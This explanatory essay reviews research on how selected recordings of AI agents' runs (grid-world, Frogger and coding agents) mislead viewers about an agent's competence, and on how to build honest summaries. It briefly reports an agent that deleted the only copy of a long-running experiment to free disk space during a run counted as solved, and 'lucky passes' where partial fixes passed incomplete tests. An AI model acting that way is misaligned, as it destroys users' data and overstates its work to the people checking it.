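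A summary of the moments where an agent's choice matters most can only include moments that were recorded. In an experiment in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021), the clips of these critical states all came from runs that started in one room, but the agent was weak in runs that started in another.

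## What a set of only successful or only failed runs leaves out

Agents succeed mostly on easy tasks and fail mostly on hard ones, so sorting their runs by outcome also sorts them by task difficulty. A viewer who sees only successes can't learn the success rate and misses most of the situations in which the agent struggles. Telling them the true success rate would not reveal those situations.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects. A run succeeds if the agent's fix passes the project's tests. The agent succeeded in 68 percent of its runs, but it solved 77 tasks all eight times and never solved 28. About three-quarters of its successes therefore came from tasks it never failed, and nearly 60 percent of its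 failures came from tasks it never solved. Only the other 45 tasks could appear in both a set of successes and a set of failures. Showing more successes would still leave out the 28 unsolved tasks.

Viewers can't easily guess which tasks are missing. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, examined 19 coding agents on all 500 tasks in the collection and found 55 that no agent solved. Twelve of these needed no more than ten changed lines in one file, and human reviewers had estimated that each would take an hour at most. Another 25 tasks needed equally small fixes, and every agent solved all of them. Someone who watched only those successes would have no reason to expect the agents to fail the other twelve.

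### Clips from the room where the agent succeeds

Frost and colleagues tested what people conclude about an agent when they don't see it in difficult situations. Their agent moved square by square through four connected rooms towards a goal. It usually succeeded when it started in the room where it had trained, and usually failed when it started in another room. The researchers chose most of the clips by starting room, which therefore had much the same effect as choosing them by outcome.

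Each participant watched ten clips. One group saw random runs from the training room, and another saw runs from that room containing critical states, defined here as the moments when the agent chose its actions most consistently. A third group saw what the agent did after a separate program had steered it to varied positions around the map.

Participants then answered ten questions about the room where the agent usually failed. Each question showed a starting position and three videos of what might happen next, one of which showed the agent's real behaviour. The other two came from different policies, one that always reached the goal and one that failed in a visibly different way.

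| Clips | Picked the agent's real behaviour (10 viewers per group) | Predicted success or failure correctly (17 to 21 viewers per group) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 63% |
| Critical states | 15% | 64% |
| Varied positions | 36% | 69% |

A person who had learned nothing from the clips would guess, and would be right about 33 percent of the time. Viewers of random clips did far worse, so the clips must have misled them about the agent. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, even with only ten viewers. If each viewer had picked one kind of video at random and stuck with it for all ten questions, the chance that all ten viewers would pick a wrong kind is less than 2 percent. The 15 percent for critical states is weaker evidence, because on the same assumption there is about a 10 percent chance that at most one of the ten viewers would be right.

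Frost and colleagues don't report which wrong answer was more popular, but most of the misled viewers probably chose the video in which the agent reached the goal, as it had in the clips. The researchers noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation probably does well everywhere.

Random clips produced the worst result. Random selection protects viewers from being misled only if it draws on all the situations they have to judge, and here it drew on a single room. Clips from varied positions led to significantly better answers than the other two kinds, but at 36 percent, those answers were barely better than chance. Apparently, people who saw these clips were not misled but also did not learn to recognise how the agent fails.

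The second column of results comes from a different task, in which viewers predicted whether an agent would reach the goal from positions in all four rooms. One agent could succeed only from the top-left room, and the other only from the bottom-right. The random and critical-state clips all came from the top-left room, so they made the first agent look capable and the second incapable. The three groups did not differ significantly, and none did well. Each agent failed from three of the four rooms, so if the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always answered "failure" would have scored about 75 percent. The published scores combine the two agents, so they do not show whether favourable or adverse clips did more harm.

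Frost and colleagues measured what people expected an agent to do. The large studies of coding agents measured only the runs, so any claim about how seeing those runs would affect a viewer's estimate of the agent's competence is an inference.

### Why failed runs are longer

Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, compared the runs of three coding agents on two sets of bugs. Failed runs were on average between 12.6 and 82.5 percent longer than successful ones. The gap was largest for OpenHands, whose successful runs on SWE-bench Verified averaged 54 steps and whose failed runs averaged 99. Its runs there averaged about 75 steps overall, so a viewer who saw only successes would underestimate the average length by more than a quarter, and one who saw only failures would overestimate it by about a third. Both would misjudge the cost of running the agent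 in the same direction as they misjudged the length.

The length of a run depends partly on the task, so viewers might also be wrong to take a long run as a sign of failure. Suppose an agent always takes 30 steps on easy tasks and 60 on hard ones, whether or not it succeeds, and solves 90 percent of the easy tasks and 30 percent of the hard ones. If it attempts equal numbers of each, its successes average 37.5 steps and its failures about 56, a 50 percent difference that comes entirely from the mix of tasks.

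Real agents show a similar pattern. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that each of their 19 agents took longer when it failed, by 14 to 112 percent. But when they compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs across the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. The agents that succeed on a given task tend to be the better ones, and they may work more thoroughly. Separating the effect of run length from differences between agents would take repeated runs of the same agent on the same task, and this study had one run of each agent per task. Either way, someone who stops a run because it has gone on longer than the successes they saw may be stopping useful work on a hard problem.

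Showing only successful or only failed runs can also hide a decline. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* is a study of pairs of language-model agents playing a game in which one player describes something for the other to identify.

The agents in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) failed much more often in later rounds, and the failed rounds were substantially longer. A viewer shown only the successful rounds would think the agents' performance was steady, because those rounds took about as many turns late in the game as early on.

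Selecting runs by outcome may distort the picture of an agent's working habits less. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents which read more code before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents). In the six agents they examined more closely, this habit hardly changed with the size of the fix. Someone who saw only an agent's successes could probably describe such a habit correctly, but would have to compare several agents to learn that it matters.

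### Lucky passes and survived mistakes

A set of successes can also make an agent look more skilful than it was in those runs. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied 1,136 passing runs by agents built on eight language models in *AGENTLENS*. Their software labelled each step as exploring, editing, checking or bookkeeping, then compared each run with other successful runs on the same task and scored it out of 100 for taking the necessary steps in a sensible order. The researchers called the 122 runs (10.7 percent) that scored below 47 "lucky passes".

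In 42 of these runs, the agent kept trying similar things until one worked. In 41, it made a partial fix that passed because the tests were incomplete. Another 19 were short runs in which the agent never checked its work, and five involved long, unfocused exploration. The remaining 15 took an unusual but valid approach, which hardly counts as luck. Without them, the share falls to 9.4 percent. The figure also depends on the cutoff and leaves out tasks with fewer than five passing runs, which are probably the hardest.

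An agent can pass its tests after repeated attempts or with only a partial fix. A viewer who sees only that these runs passed would give the agent too much credit. Watching the whole run would reveal the repeated attempts, but a viewer who trusts the tests might still mistake a partial fix for a success.

Ranking agents by the quality of their successful runs can put an agent that fails more often above one that fails less. The agent using GPT-4o passed 34.9 percent of its runs, the lowest rate of the eight, but its passing runs had the third-highest average quality. The agent using Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3 percent but came sixth on quality, with 18.7 percent of its passes classed as lucky. Someone who watched only passing runs and looked closely at the work could therefore prefer the GPT-4o agent, which failed almost two-thirds of the time. The quality ranking stayed the same on the 22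 tasks that all eight agents solved, so GPT-4o's high place isn't just a result of passing easier tasks.

Failed runs often contain good work too. The score includes ten points for passing. Without those points, every lucky pass scores below 37, while 54.9 percent of the failed runs score at least 40. By this measure, more than half of the failures followed a better process than any lucky pass. A viewer who saw only failures and judged the agent by their outcomes would overlook how close it often came to passing.

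A set of only successful or only failed runs also hides how often an agent recovers from its mistakes. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had annotators mark the first mistake in 2,518 runs covering software repair, computer use and biological data analysis. When an agent made a mistake, it still solved the task 30.5 percent of the time. That rate would appear to be 100 percent in a set of successes and zero in a set of failures, so viewers of either set would misjudge how much supervision the agent needs.

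In some successful runs, the agent also does damage. In one run counted as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. A clip of the finished task would not show the deletion.

### Failed runs in which a reader finds no mistake

A viewer can watch a failed run and not notice the mistake. Shen and colleagues gave 40 complete runs to a person with a software-engineering background without revealing which had succeeded. The reader found no mistake in seven of the 30 failed runs and marked a mistake in one of the ten successful ones. Claude Opus 5.5, reading the same pages under the same instructions, found no mistake in 11 of the failed runs or in any of the successful ones. The share of failed runs that look sound is uncertain, since there was only one human reader and 30 failures, but some clearly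 do. Someone who watched those runs without knowing the outcome could count them as evidence of competence.

Even when the human reader marked a mistake, the mark often wasn't where the run went wrong. Shen and colleagues restarted the agent from successive points in a failed run and counted how often it then succeeded. They checked ten of the reader's marks this way, and at five of them the agent's chance of success had not fallen.

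In 35 of the 47 failed runs analysed, the largest fall came at or before the agent's first change to the code, usually while it was only reading. Typically, the agent adopted a wrong explanation of the bug, and visible problems appeared later. In 30 runs, no single step accounted for half of the total loss. Someone who sees only failed runs will therefore tend to identify the bad edit or the failing test as the agent's weakness, and an engineer who acts on that judgment may fix the wrong thing.

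Readers who know that a run failed have a different problem, because they know there is a fault to find. In *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators worked backwards from the failing test in failed runs and looked for wasted steps in successful ones. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators had details of each failure, but on some runs all three picked different critical steps. Two annotators agreed much more closely on 1,184 failed runs in *Failure as a Process* (2026), scoring between 0.78 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. However, both were checking the same AI-written draft, and two readers can agree on a step that didn't affect the outcome.

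### Showing people the runs of language-model agents

No published study appears to have shown people only a language-model agent's successful recorded runs, or only its failed ones, and then measured how competent they thought it was. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asked participants about five kinds of failure, but the participants read scenarios, so their answers couldn't be checked against an agent's record.

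Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, came closer. Sixteen users of coding agents each supplied a recording of one of their working sessions. A program that imitated the user's requests and objections then replayed part of the session with three other agents. The users predicted how the agents would rank, read the replays without knowing which agent was which, and ranked them again. Fourteen changed their ranking, and ten changed their first choice. Twelve concluded that a smaller, cheaper model was enough for their session.

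The researchers didn't choose the replays by outcome. They also had no correct ranking for each session, so the study shows that a few runs can change people's minds about which agent is better, but not that the new opinion is more accurate. Each participant saw only one session, with at most three turns per agent.

A separate test by Kim and colleagues, which compared five models on 58 tasks without human participants, suggests that generalising from one session is risky. GPT-6 Sol ranked first on the 35 tasks where the user's requests didn't depend on what happened during the run, but fourth on the 23 where some requests did. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked fourth on the first group and first on the second. The groups are small and each model ran each task only once, so chance may explain part of the reversal. Still, a user who watched every run in a session with one kind of task, both successes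 and failures, could choose the wrong agent for the other kind.

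## What people infer from one success or failure about other tasks

Viewers who forget that somebody selected the clips will misjudge how often an agent succeeds at the tasks in them. They make another error when they extend that judgment to tasks the clips don't show, as people did when they expected Frost and colleagues' agent to cope with new starting points. To extend it, they have to assume that certain abilities go together, and most people base that assumption on their experience of other people. Someone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add fractions, but an AI system that can solve the equations may still get the fractions wrong.

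### Why an easy failure counts for more than a hard one

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit human projection and describe it with a model from educational testing. An agent has one level of ability, each task has one level of difficulty, and the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. A viewer who doesn't know what an AI finds difficult falls back on what people find difficult:

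perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI.

If λ is 0, the viewer judges the AI on its own terms, and if λ is 1, the viewer judges it exactly like a person.

Suppose a strong agent solves 90 percent of easy tasks and 50 percent of hard ones, while a weak agent solves 75 and 25 percent. A viewer who sees one result and wonders which agent produced it should reason as follows:

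| Result | Chance for the strong agent | Chance for the weak agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on an easy task | 90% | 75% | 1.2 to 1 for the strong agent |
| Success on a hard task | 50% | 25% | 2 to 1 for the strong agent |
| Failure on an easy task | 10% | 25% | 2.5 to 1 for the weak agent |
| Failure on a hard task | 50% | 75% | 1.5 to 1 for the weak agent |

Success on a hard task and failure on an easy one are the most informative results, because the first suggests that an agent can also do easier tasks and the second suggests that it will fail at harder ones. This reasoning is sound for people, but it works for an AI only if the tasks people find hard are also harder for the AI.

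Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people expect an AI to do worse on questions that humans find harder. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82 percent correctly and did about as well on the hard questions as on the easy ones. Yet the 911 participants who estimated its chances of answering correctly gave it about 90 percent on the easiest questions and 65 percent on the hardest, overrating it on easy questions and underrating it on hard ones.

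Participants then estimated the agent's chance of answering a hard question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. A success on a hard question raised estimates of ChatGPT by about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy question lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. In a smaller group who judged a person instead, the differences were about 16 and 11 points. The question being predicted was always hard, so the other hard questions resembled it more closely than the easy ones did. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that this similarity could have enlarged the difference between successes and reduced the difference between failures.

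### Whether experience corrects the error

In another experiment, 117 participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to a person or an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of each. The best plan was to assign the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. Anyone who ranks people and AI on a single scale of ability can't arrive at this plan, because they would expect whichever is better at one kind of problem to be better at both.

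When the AI had the name Morgan and a human-like logo, 34 percent of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds of problem, compared with 15 percent when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Fifty-five percent chose the best plan with Morgan, compared with 73 percent with the black box. An earlier sample of 309 people also overused the black box less than Morgan, but they weren't more likely to choose the best plan with it. Dreyfuss and Raux suspect that many people in that sample misjudged which problems people found hard, so they told the later group which problems came from grade school and which from high school.

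These participants saw results only from the person or AI they had picked. Someone who never gives the AI easy problems won't find out how it does on them, so a user's choices can produce a selected sample even if no one edits the results.

The researchers also tested projection with Dewey, a real chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 parents and prospective parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. For one group, the useless answers were near misses, such as advice on where to install a car seat when someone had asked which brand to buy. The other group saw answers further from the question, such as one about brands of baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds equally useless.

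The strange answers lowered estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80 percent more than the near misses did. Afterwards, 39 percent of people who had seen the strange answers chose a link to the chatbot over a list of articles, compared with 49 percent of those who had seen the near misses. In the next three weeks, 1.3 percent of the first group and 3.3 percent of the second used Dewey, but those are only about 6 and 15 people. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked, so a bizarre mismatch is weak evidence about the quality of its other answers.

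People who know little about an AI may do best to start from what they know about other people, so Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection a bias. But projection gives whoever selects the clips a lot of influence over what viewers conclude.

### Which tasks people connect

Human difficulty can't explain every inference, because people also decide which tasks have anything to do with each other. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these decisions the human generalization function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), a person's estimate of the chance that model f will answer question x correctly after the person has seen its answer to question x′. The effect of seeing that answer is

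Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f),

where b(x | f) is the person's estimate beforehand.

The researchers collected 18,972 such before-and-after estimates, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the two estimates were the same. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, should leave beliefs about arithmetic unchanged. A clip will therefore affect a viewer's judgment mostly on tasks that seem related to the one it shows.

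People largely agree on which tasks are related. A small language model trained on the answers picked out the pairs that changed people's beliefs with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based only on whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. The trained model also predicted that a wrong answer would change beliefs about another question 46 percent of the time, and a right answer 32 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because most of the training data came from pairs the researchers had picked as likely to change beliefs, but the gap between them matches the data. In one of their examples, which fits the table above, seeing an AI get a basic question about colour right hardly affects what people expect of it in advanced chemistry, but seeing it get the question wrong does.

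Vafa and colleagues also show how generalising from a success can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it succeed at multivariable calculus may trust it with all mathematics, and so get more wrong answers than a user who gives the first model only arithmetic.

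Similar failures occurred with Llama-2, a real model. People who saw it solve an economics problem became more confident that it could do a basic sum, which it got wrong.

Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. A right answer earned b, the person's estimate of the probability that it would be right, and a wrong answer earned α(1 − b). The weight on wrong answers, α, is larger for users who need more confidence before relying on a model, which they do only when b is at least α/(1 + α). GPT-4 scored highest for users who required 50 percent confidence and lowest for those who required 99 percent. The researchers conclude that the most capable models can give people false confidence when mistakes are serious. At the 99 percent threshold, however, all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392, and they were based on 500 sampled pairs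 of questions and on predicted beliefs rather than new human judgments. The calculus example shows that the effect can happen, but such small differences are weak evidence that the effect was strongest for GPT-4.

### Expecting an AI to be good at everything or nothing

People appear to generalise more widely about an AI than about a person. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. The researchers chose AI models that were about as accurate on each topic as their human counterparts. Two-thirds of the participants saw the true scores after every set.

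The researchers analysed the estimates with a testing model in which a score depends on ability minus difficulty. A version with a separate ability for each topic fitted better than a version with a single ability, so participants noticed that agents have strengths and weaknesses. But they expected an AI's abilities on the four topics to be much more strongly correlated than a person's, although the true correlations were similar.

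This made the AI's weak topics hard to find. When participants learned that a low-scoring AI had done worse than they expected, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, even though their estimates for mathematics and video games had already been too low. After 16 sets, their estimates for the separate topics were still too close to the AI's overall average, even though they had seen every score on every topic. People who see only successes, or successes in only one field, will presumably be worse at finding weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues ran the experiment in January 2023, when few people had much experience with chatbots, and tested only trivia, so the effect may be weaker now or in other settings.

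### An experiment in which difficulty made little difference

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found no clear sign that errors on easy tasks put people off more than errors on hard ones, although they had expected this. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, which ranged from a chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

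Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them $0.50. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think using the tool is worth.

The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. It was $0.23 when the errors were on easy diagrams and $0.25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161).

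The bids fell surprisingly little as the number of errors rose. For someone who cares only about average winnings and expects the tool to keep up its record, the chance was worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. That is a drop of 20 cents, while the bids dropped by 6. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so they may have doubted their ability to do it well. But if they had all given themselves, say, a 60 percent chance of writing good instructions, the bids would have been $0.27, $0.21 and $0.15. Constant self-doubt therefore explains why the bids were low, but not why they fell so slowly. Participants had also seen a summary of the results, so they are unlikely to have overlooked the error rate.

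The diagram experiment found no effect of difficulty, but it wasn't precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the one Dreyfuss and Raux found. Their 5-point difference between easy and hard failures would be worth about 2.5 cents in these bids, and the experiment was designed to detect differences of around 5 cents.

The design also showed everyone all ten diagrams, so participants who saw the tool fail at easy ones also saw it succeed at hard ones. In the example with the strong and weak agents, an easy failure together with a hard success favours the weak agent by 1.25 to 1, and so does an easy success together with a hard failure. More generally, in a standard version of the testing model, if all agents attempt the same tasks, the estimate of an agent's ability depends only on how many tasks it succeeds at, not on which ones. Human projection therefore predicts little or no effect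 in this experiment. It predicts a much larger one when a summary shows only the failures or only the successes, because the results that would offset them are missing.

Another explanation from Anthis and colleagues is that both patterns of errors were easy to spot, so participants could predict the tool equally well in either case. They also found some signs that difficulty matters. Errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' opinion of AI in general more than errors on hard ones did (p = 0.036). Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy diagrams bid less than those who saw five on hard ones. The researchers hadn't planned the second comparison, but the result would make sense if people who follow AI have learned to expect odd mistakes.

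### Slow updating and beliefs that carry over

People may also have responded weakly to the tool's errors because they generally change their minds about AI too slowly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people used a simulated assistant for ten rounds each of checking grammar, planning a day trip and answering questions about pictures. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30, 60 and 90 percent on these tasks. After each round, participants learned the right answer and estimated the chance that the assistant's next answer would be correct.

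The researchers compared each change of mind with the change that Bayes' rule requires. They first asked participants how much a single right or wrong answer would shift their estimate. From this they calculated n₀, the number of earlier observations that a participant's starting belief was worth. After the t-th answer, an estimate of m should move by

(f − m) / (n₀ + t),

where f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who starts at 70 percent with an n₀ of 9 should drop by 7 points after one wrong answer. On average, participants moved by 52 percent of the required amount, which here would be less than 4 points.

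Slow updating should make one-sided clips less harmful. In the earlier example of four successes picked from 50 runs, a viewer who took them for a random sample, but changed their estimate only about half as much as a random sample would warrant, would end up at 67 percent instead of 83. That is still well above the justified 54. But a viewer who updates slowly will also take longer to correct this first impression after seeing a fair sample.

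First impressions also spread to other tasks. When participants ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the assistant's accuracy, they started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. An assistant's work on one task can be evidence of how well its makers built it, so Biswas and colleagues are too strict when they treat any carryover as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. Carryover was still a poor guide in this experiment, because the assistant was 90 percent accurate on the picture questions and 30 percent accurate on the grammar task.

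### Which clips should mislead most

Nobody appears to have shown people clips of an agent sorted by both outcome and how hard the tasks are for humans, then compared what people expected of the agent on other tasks with how it performed. The predictions here are therefore inferences from experiments that used single answers, scores and complete sets of results.

Favourable clips are probably most misleading when they show successes at tasks people find hard, by an agent that fails at tasks people find easy, because viewers will assume it can do the easy tasks too. Clips of Mehtiyev and Assunção's coding agents succeeding at hard tasks could mislead viewers this way, since the agents all failed at some very small bug fixes. Clips of successes at easy tasks will probably raise expectations less, even in an equally selective summary.

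Clips of a generally reliable agent making a mistake no person would make should lower viewers' opinion of the agent more than other clips of failures. These mistakes aren't necessarily the agent's most serious ones. Users in *Babysitting AI Agents* rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice, and viewers won't think less of an agent because of a failure they don't notice.

Viewers could rank agents wrongly even when the same rule selects every agent's clips. If one agent's successes look difficult and another's look routine, viewers will probably prefer the first, regardless of the agents' success rates. Identifying an agent's weak spots should be even harder, because people who expect an AI to be uniformly good or bad will treat a failure as a sign of low ability everywhere instead of asking what was special about that task.

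In the Frogger study, projection may partly explain why viewers who saw the high-vision agent on the logs overlooked its trouble with cars. Sequeira and Gervasio presented the agents as people, and a person who keeps reaching the river can presumably handle the road.

All of these predictions depend on a mismatch between what is difficult for the agent and what is difficult for people. Where the two match, success on a hard task is strong evidence of ability, and a viewer who generalises from it will often be right. The clip doesn't show whether they match. A human name, face or voice probably makes viewers more likely to assume that they do, as Morgan's presentation seems to have done.

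## How to build a summary that supports a correct judgment

A clip doesn't show how often the agent behaves that way or why the clip was chosen. The person making the summary can calculate the frequency from the full record and knows the selection rule, so a caption could include both. After the Frogger study, Sequeira and Gervasio similarly suggested adding figures on the agent's overall performance and short descriptions of what the clips show about its behaviour. They didn't test either idea.

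### What each design choice corrects

| Design choice | Error it addresses | Evidence from viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Misjudging the success rate because successes and failures had unequal chances of selection | Viewers often ranked agents worse than with clips of important moments. The studies of agent clips didn't ask for a success rate |
| Both ends of a scale | Taking an agent's best or worst moments for its normal play | In Frogger, this avoided the worst errors about level but was unreliable for weak spots |
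| Common plus rare situations | Overlooking ordinary play or unusual situations | Best overall results in Frogger |
| A path from difficulty to success | Seeing isolated moments without the strategy that connects them | In Frogger, good for ranking but poor for the high-vision agent's level |
| Varied starting points | Assuming that the agent copes everywhere | Frost and colleagues found that this prevented false predictions, but viewers did little better than chance |
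| A stated success rate | Estimating the rate from the share of successful clips | Untested in Frogger. A stated average partly corrected readers of weight-loss advertisements |
| A caption naming the selection rule | Taking selected clips for a random sample | Untested in Frogger. Reminders about missing cases helped in some experiments on numbers and investment funds |
| Few kinds of clip | Confusion about what the clips have in common | Six kinds in one Frogger summary did poorly, but nobody varied the number of kinds separately |

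Random sampling is the only method in this table that, on average, keeps successes and failures in their real proportions. It did poorly in several ranking experiments, but it is still suitable for showing how an agent normally performs. A single random set can contain too many successes or failures by chance, so Huber and colleagues made ten random summaries and assigned them to different participants. A company that publishes one video can't do that, and if it keeps redrawing clips until the set looks right, the sample is no longer random.

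Sequeira and Gervasio's method can connect any two sets of states, so besides the path from difficulty to success, it could show the most likely path from an ordinary moment to one just before a death. That would show an engineer how the agent gets into trouble, but nobody seems to have tried showing viewers this kind of path.

The evidence for limiting the kinds of clip is the weakest. The viewers who saw all six kinds in one Frogger summary had no captions marking which clips were typical or rare. With captions, a varied summary might work well.

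### A worked example with ten clips

Suppose a summary contains ten clips, each showing one complete attempt by a frog to reach a lilypad. If the maker picks the attempts at random, the chance that the summary shows no failures is 11 percent for an agent with an 80 percent success rate (0.8¹⁰) and 90 percent for an agent with a 99 percent success rate (0.99¹⁰).

Ten successes in ten random clips suggest that an agent is competent, but they give only a rough idea of its success rate. An agent that fails in a quarter of its attempts would still succeed in all ten about 6 percent of the time. A viewer would need 299 random clips, or about 25 minutes of video at five seconds each, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one failure by an agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time.

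Anyone who wants viewers to see rare failures has to add them on purpose, and then has to say how rare they are. Suppose the 99 percent agent made 1,000 test crossings, 900 in slow traffic and 100 in fast traffic. It failed twice in slow traffic, both times by falling into the river. In fast traffic it fell into the river six times and was hit by a car twice. A summary could look like this:

| Part | Contents | Caption |
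|---|---|---|
| Opening text | No clip | "The agent reached a lilypad in 990 of 1,000 test crossings (99%). It failed in 2 of 900 crossings in slow traffic and in 8 of 100 in fast traffic." |
| Clips 1–5 | Ordinary play | "Picked at random from all 1,000 crossings." |
| Clips 6–7 | Fast traffic | "Picked at random from the 100 crossings in fast traffic." |
| Clips 8–9 | Falls into the river | "Failures. Picked at random from the 8 falls in 1,000 crossings." |
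| Clip 10 | Collision with a car | "Failure. Picked at random from the 2 collisions in 1,000 crossings." |

The opening text states how well the agent performs, so viewers don't have to estimate it. The summary includes two clips of fast traffic because a random sample of five crossings would contain none 59 percent of the time. The last three clips show how the agent fails, which the numbers can't show.

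The captions are essential because at least three of the ten clips show failures, and a viewer who took the clips for a random sample would put the success rate at 70 percent or lower. Even with the captions, some viewers will probably rate the agent too low, as the weight-loss study suggests. Putting the failures last, under their own heading, might help, but this is a guess.

The clips should show whole crossings where possible. The high-vision agent in the Frogger study lost most of its lives by using up its 100 moves, and no five-second excerpt could show that.

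If an agent succeeds in 80 percent of attempts, ten random clips will contain two failures on average, so the maker doesn't have to add any just to show that the agent fails. But a kind of failure that occurs in 2 percent of attempts would be missing from 82 percent of such summaries, so if it matters, the maker needs to add a clip of it with a caption.

The captions also have to reflect how much testing they are based on. Eight failures in 100 crossings are compatible with a true failure rate in fast traffic between about 4 and 15 percent. "8 of 100" conveys some of this uncertainty because it includes the number of crossings, which "8%" leaves out.

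### Clips for choosing between two agents

Someone choosing between two agents mostly needs to see where they behave differently. HIGHLIGHTS can miss these differences because it picks clips for each agent separately. Amitai and Amir designed an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS that builds a joint summary instead:

1. One agent, the leader, plays the game, and at every step the algorithm checks what the other agent would do.
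2. When the two choose different actions, the other agent continues alone for a few steps (five in Frogger). The algorithm then rewinds the game, and the leader plays on.
3. The algorithm scores the disagreement by comparing the states the two agents reached.
4. It keeps the five disagreements with the highest scores, leaving out clips that overlap too much. It then makes a second summary with the roles reversed, because the leader determines which situations come up.

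The score uses both agents' opinions of the two final states. Their Q-values may be on different scales, so the algorithm first rescales each agent's values to run from 0 to 1. It then adds the two agents' values for each state and takes the difference:

score = |V(leader's final state) − V(other agent's final state)|.

Suppose the agents value the leader's final state at 0.8 and 0.7, and the other state at 0.3 and 0.4. The score is (0.8 + 0.7) − (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.8. If two cars overtake a lorry on different sides and end up in the same place, the score is 0, even if each agent strongly preferred its own side.

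Seventy-four people used either these disagreement summaries or HIGHLIGHTS to pick the better Frogger player in each of three pairs. The disagreement group was significantly more likely to choose correctly for every pair. The p-values were about 0.00002 for the two pairs that included the best agent and 0.018 for the pair of weaker agents, whose average scores were close. The groups didn't differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the summaries. Part of the advantage may come from the display, because the disagreement videos showed both frogs on one screen while the HIGHLIGHTS group watched a separate video of each.

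In a second experiment, 45 people watched pairs of driving agents and judged which agent had more of a given trait. The right answers came from the rewards used in training, such as a reward for keeping a distance from other cars. For one of the two pairs, people answered significantly better with disagreement clips than with HIGHLIGHTS clips (p = 0.014), but mostly because all the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it in the bottom lane. On another question, people did somewhat worse with disagreement clips, although not significantly. In some of those clips, the agent that was supposed to keep its distance had an empty lane ahead and drove fast, which made it look careless. With only five clips, such coincidences can decide the result.

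Disagreement clips are a poor guide to how good either agent is, because they leave out everything the two agents do alike. They could even reverse a ranking if viewers see one agent do better in the five largest disagreements but don't see the hundreds of smaller ones where the other does better. A caption with the number of disagreements and each agent's average score would guard against this. The method also needs a simulator that can rewind, so it won't work with recordings of real robots. Saulières's *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists only two works on comparing policies, so there are few alternatives.

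### Clips for predicting what an agent will do

A person who works alongside an agent has to predict its actions in situations the summary doesn't include. According to *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019), the best examples for this depend on how the person extrapolates. The person may expect the agent to act as it did in the most similar example, which the paper models as imitation learning. Or they may work out from the agent's behaviour which outcomes its rewards favour, then predict what it would do to reach them, which the paper models as inverse reinforcement learning.

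The researchers first simulated viewers with each way of reasoning, and these usually predicted the agent best from a summary built for their own way. They then tested 147 people on two tasks. In a simulator of HIV treatment, with disguised names, each situation was a bar chart of six blood measurements, and the agent chose one of four combinations of two drugs. In the other task, the agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles according to the rewards attached to the colours. Participants studied 12 examples for the medical task or 24 for the grid, then predicted nine more actions.

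| Task | Correct with examples for imitation | Correct with examples for inferring rewards | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
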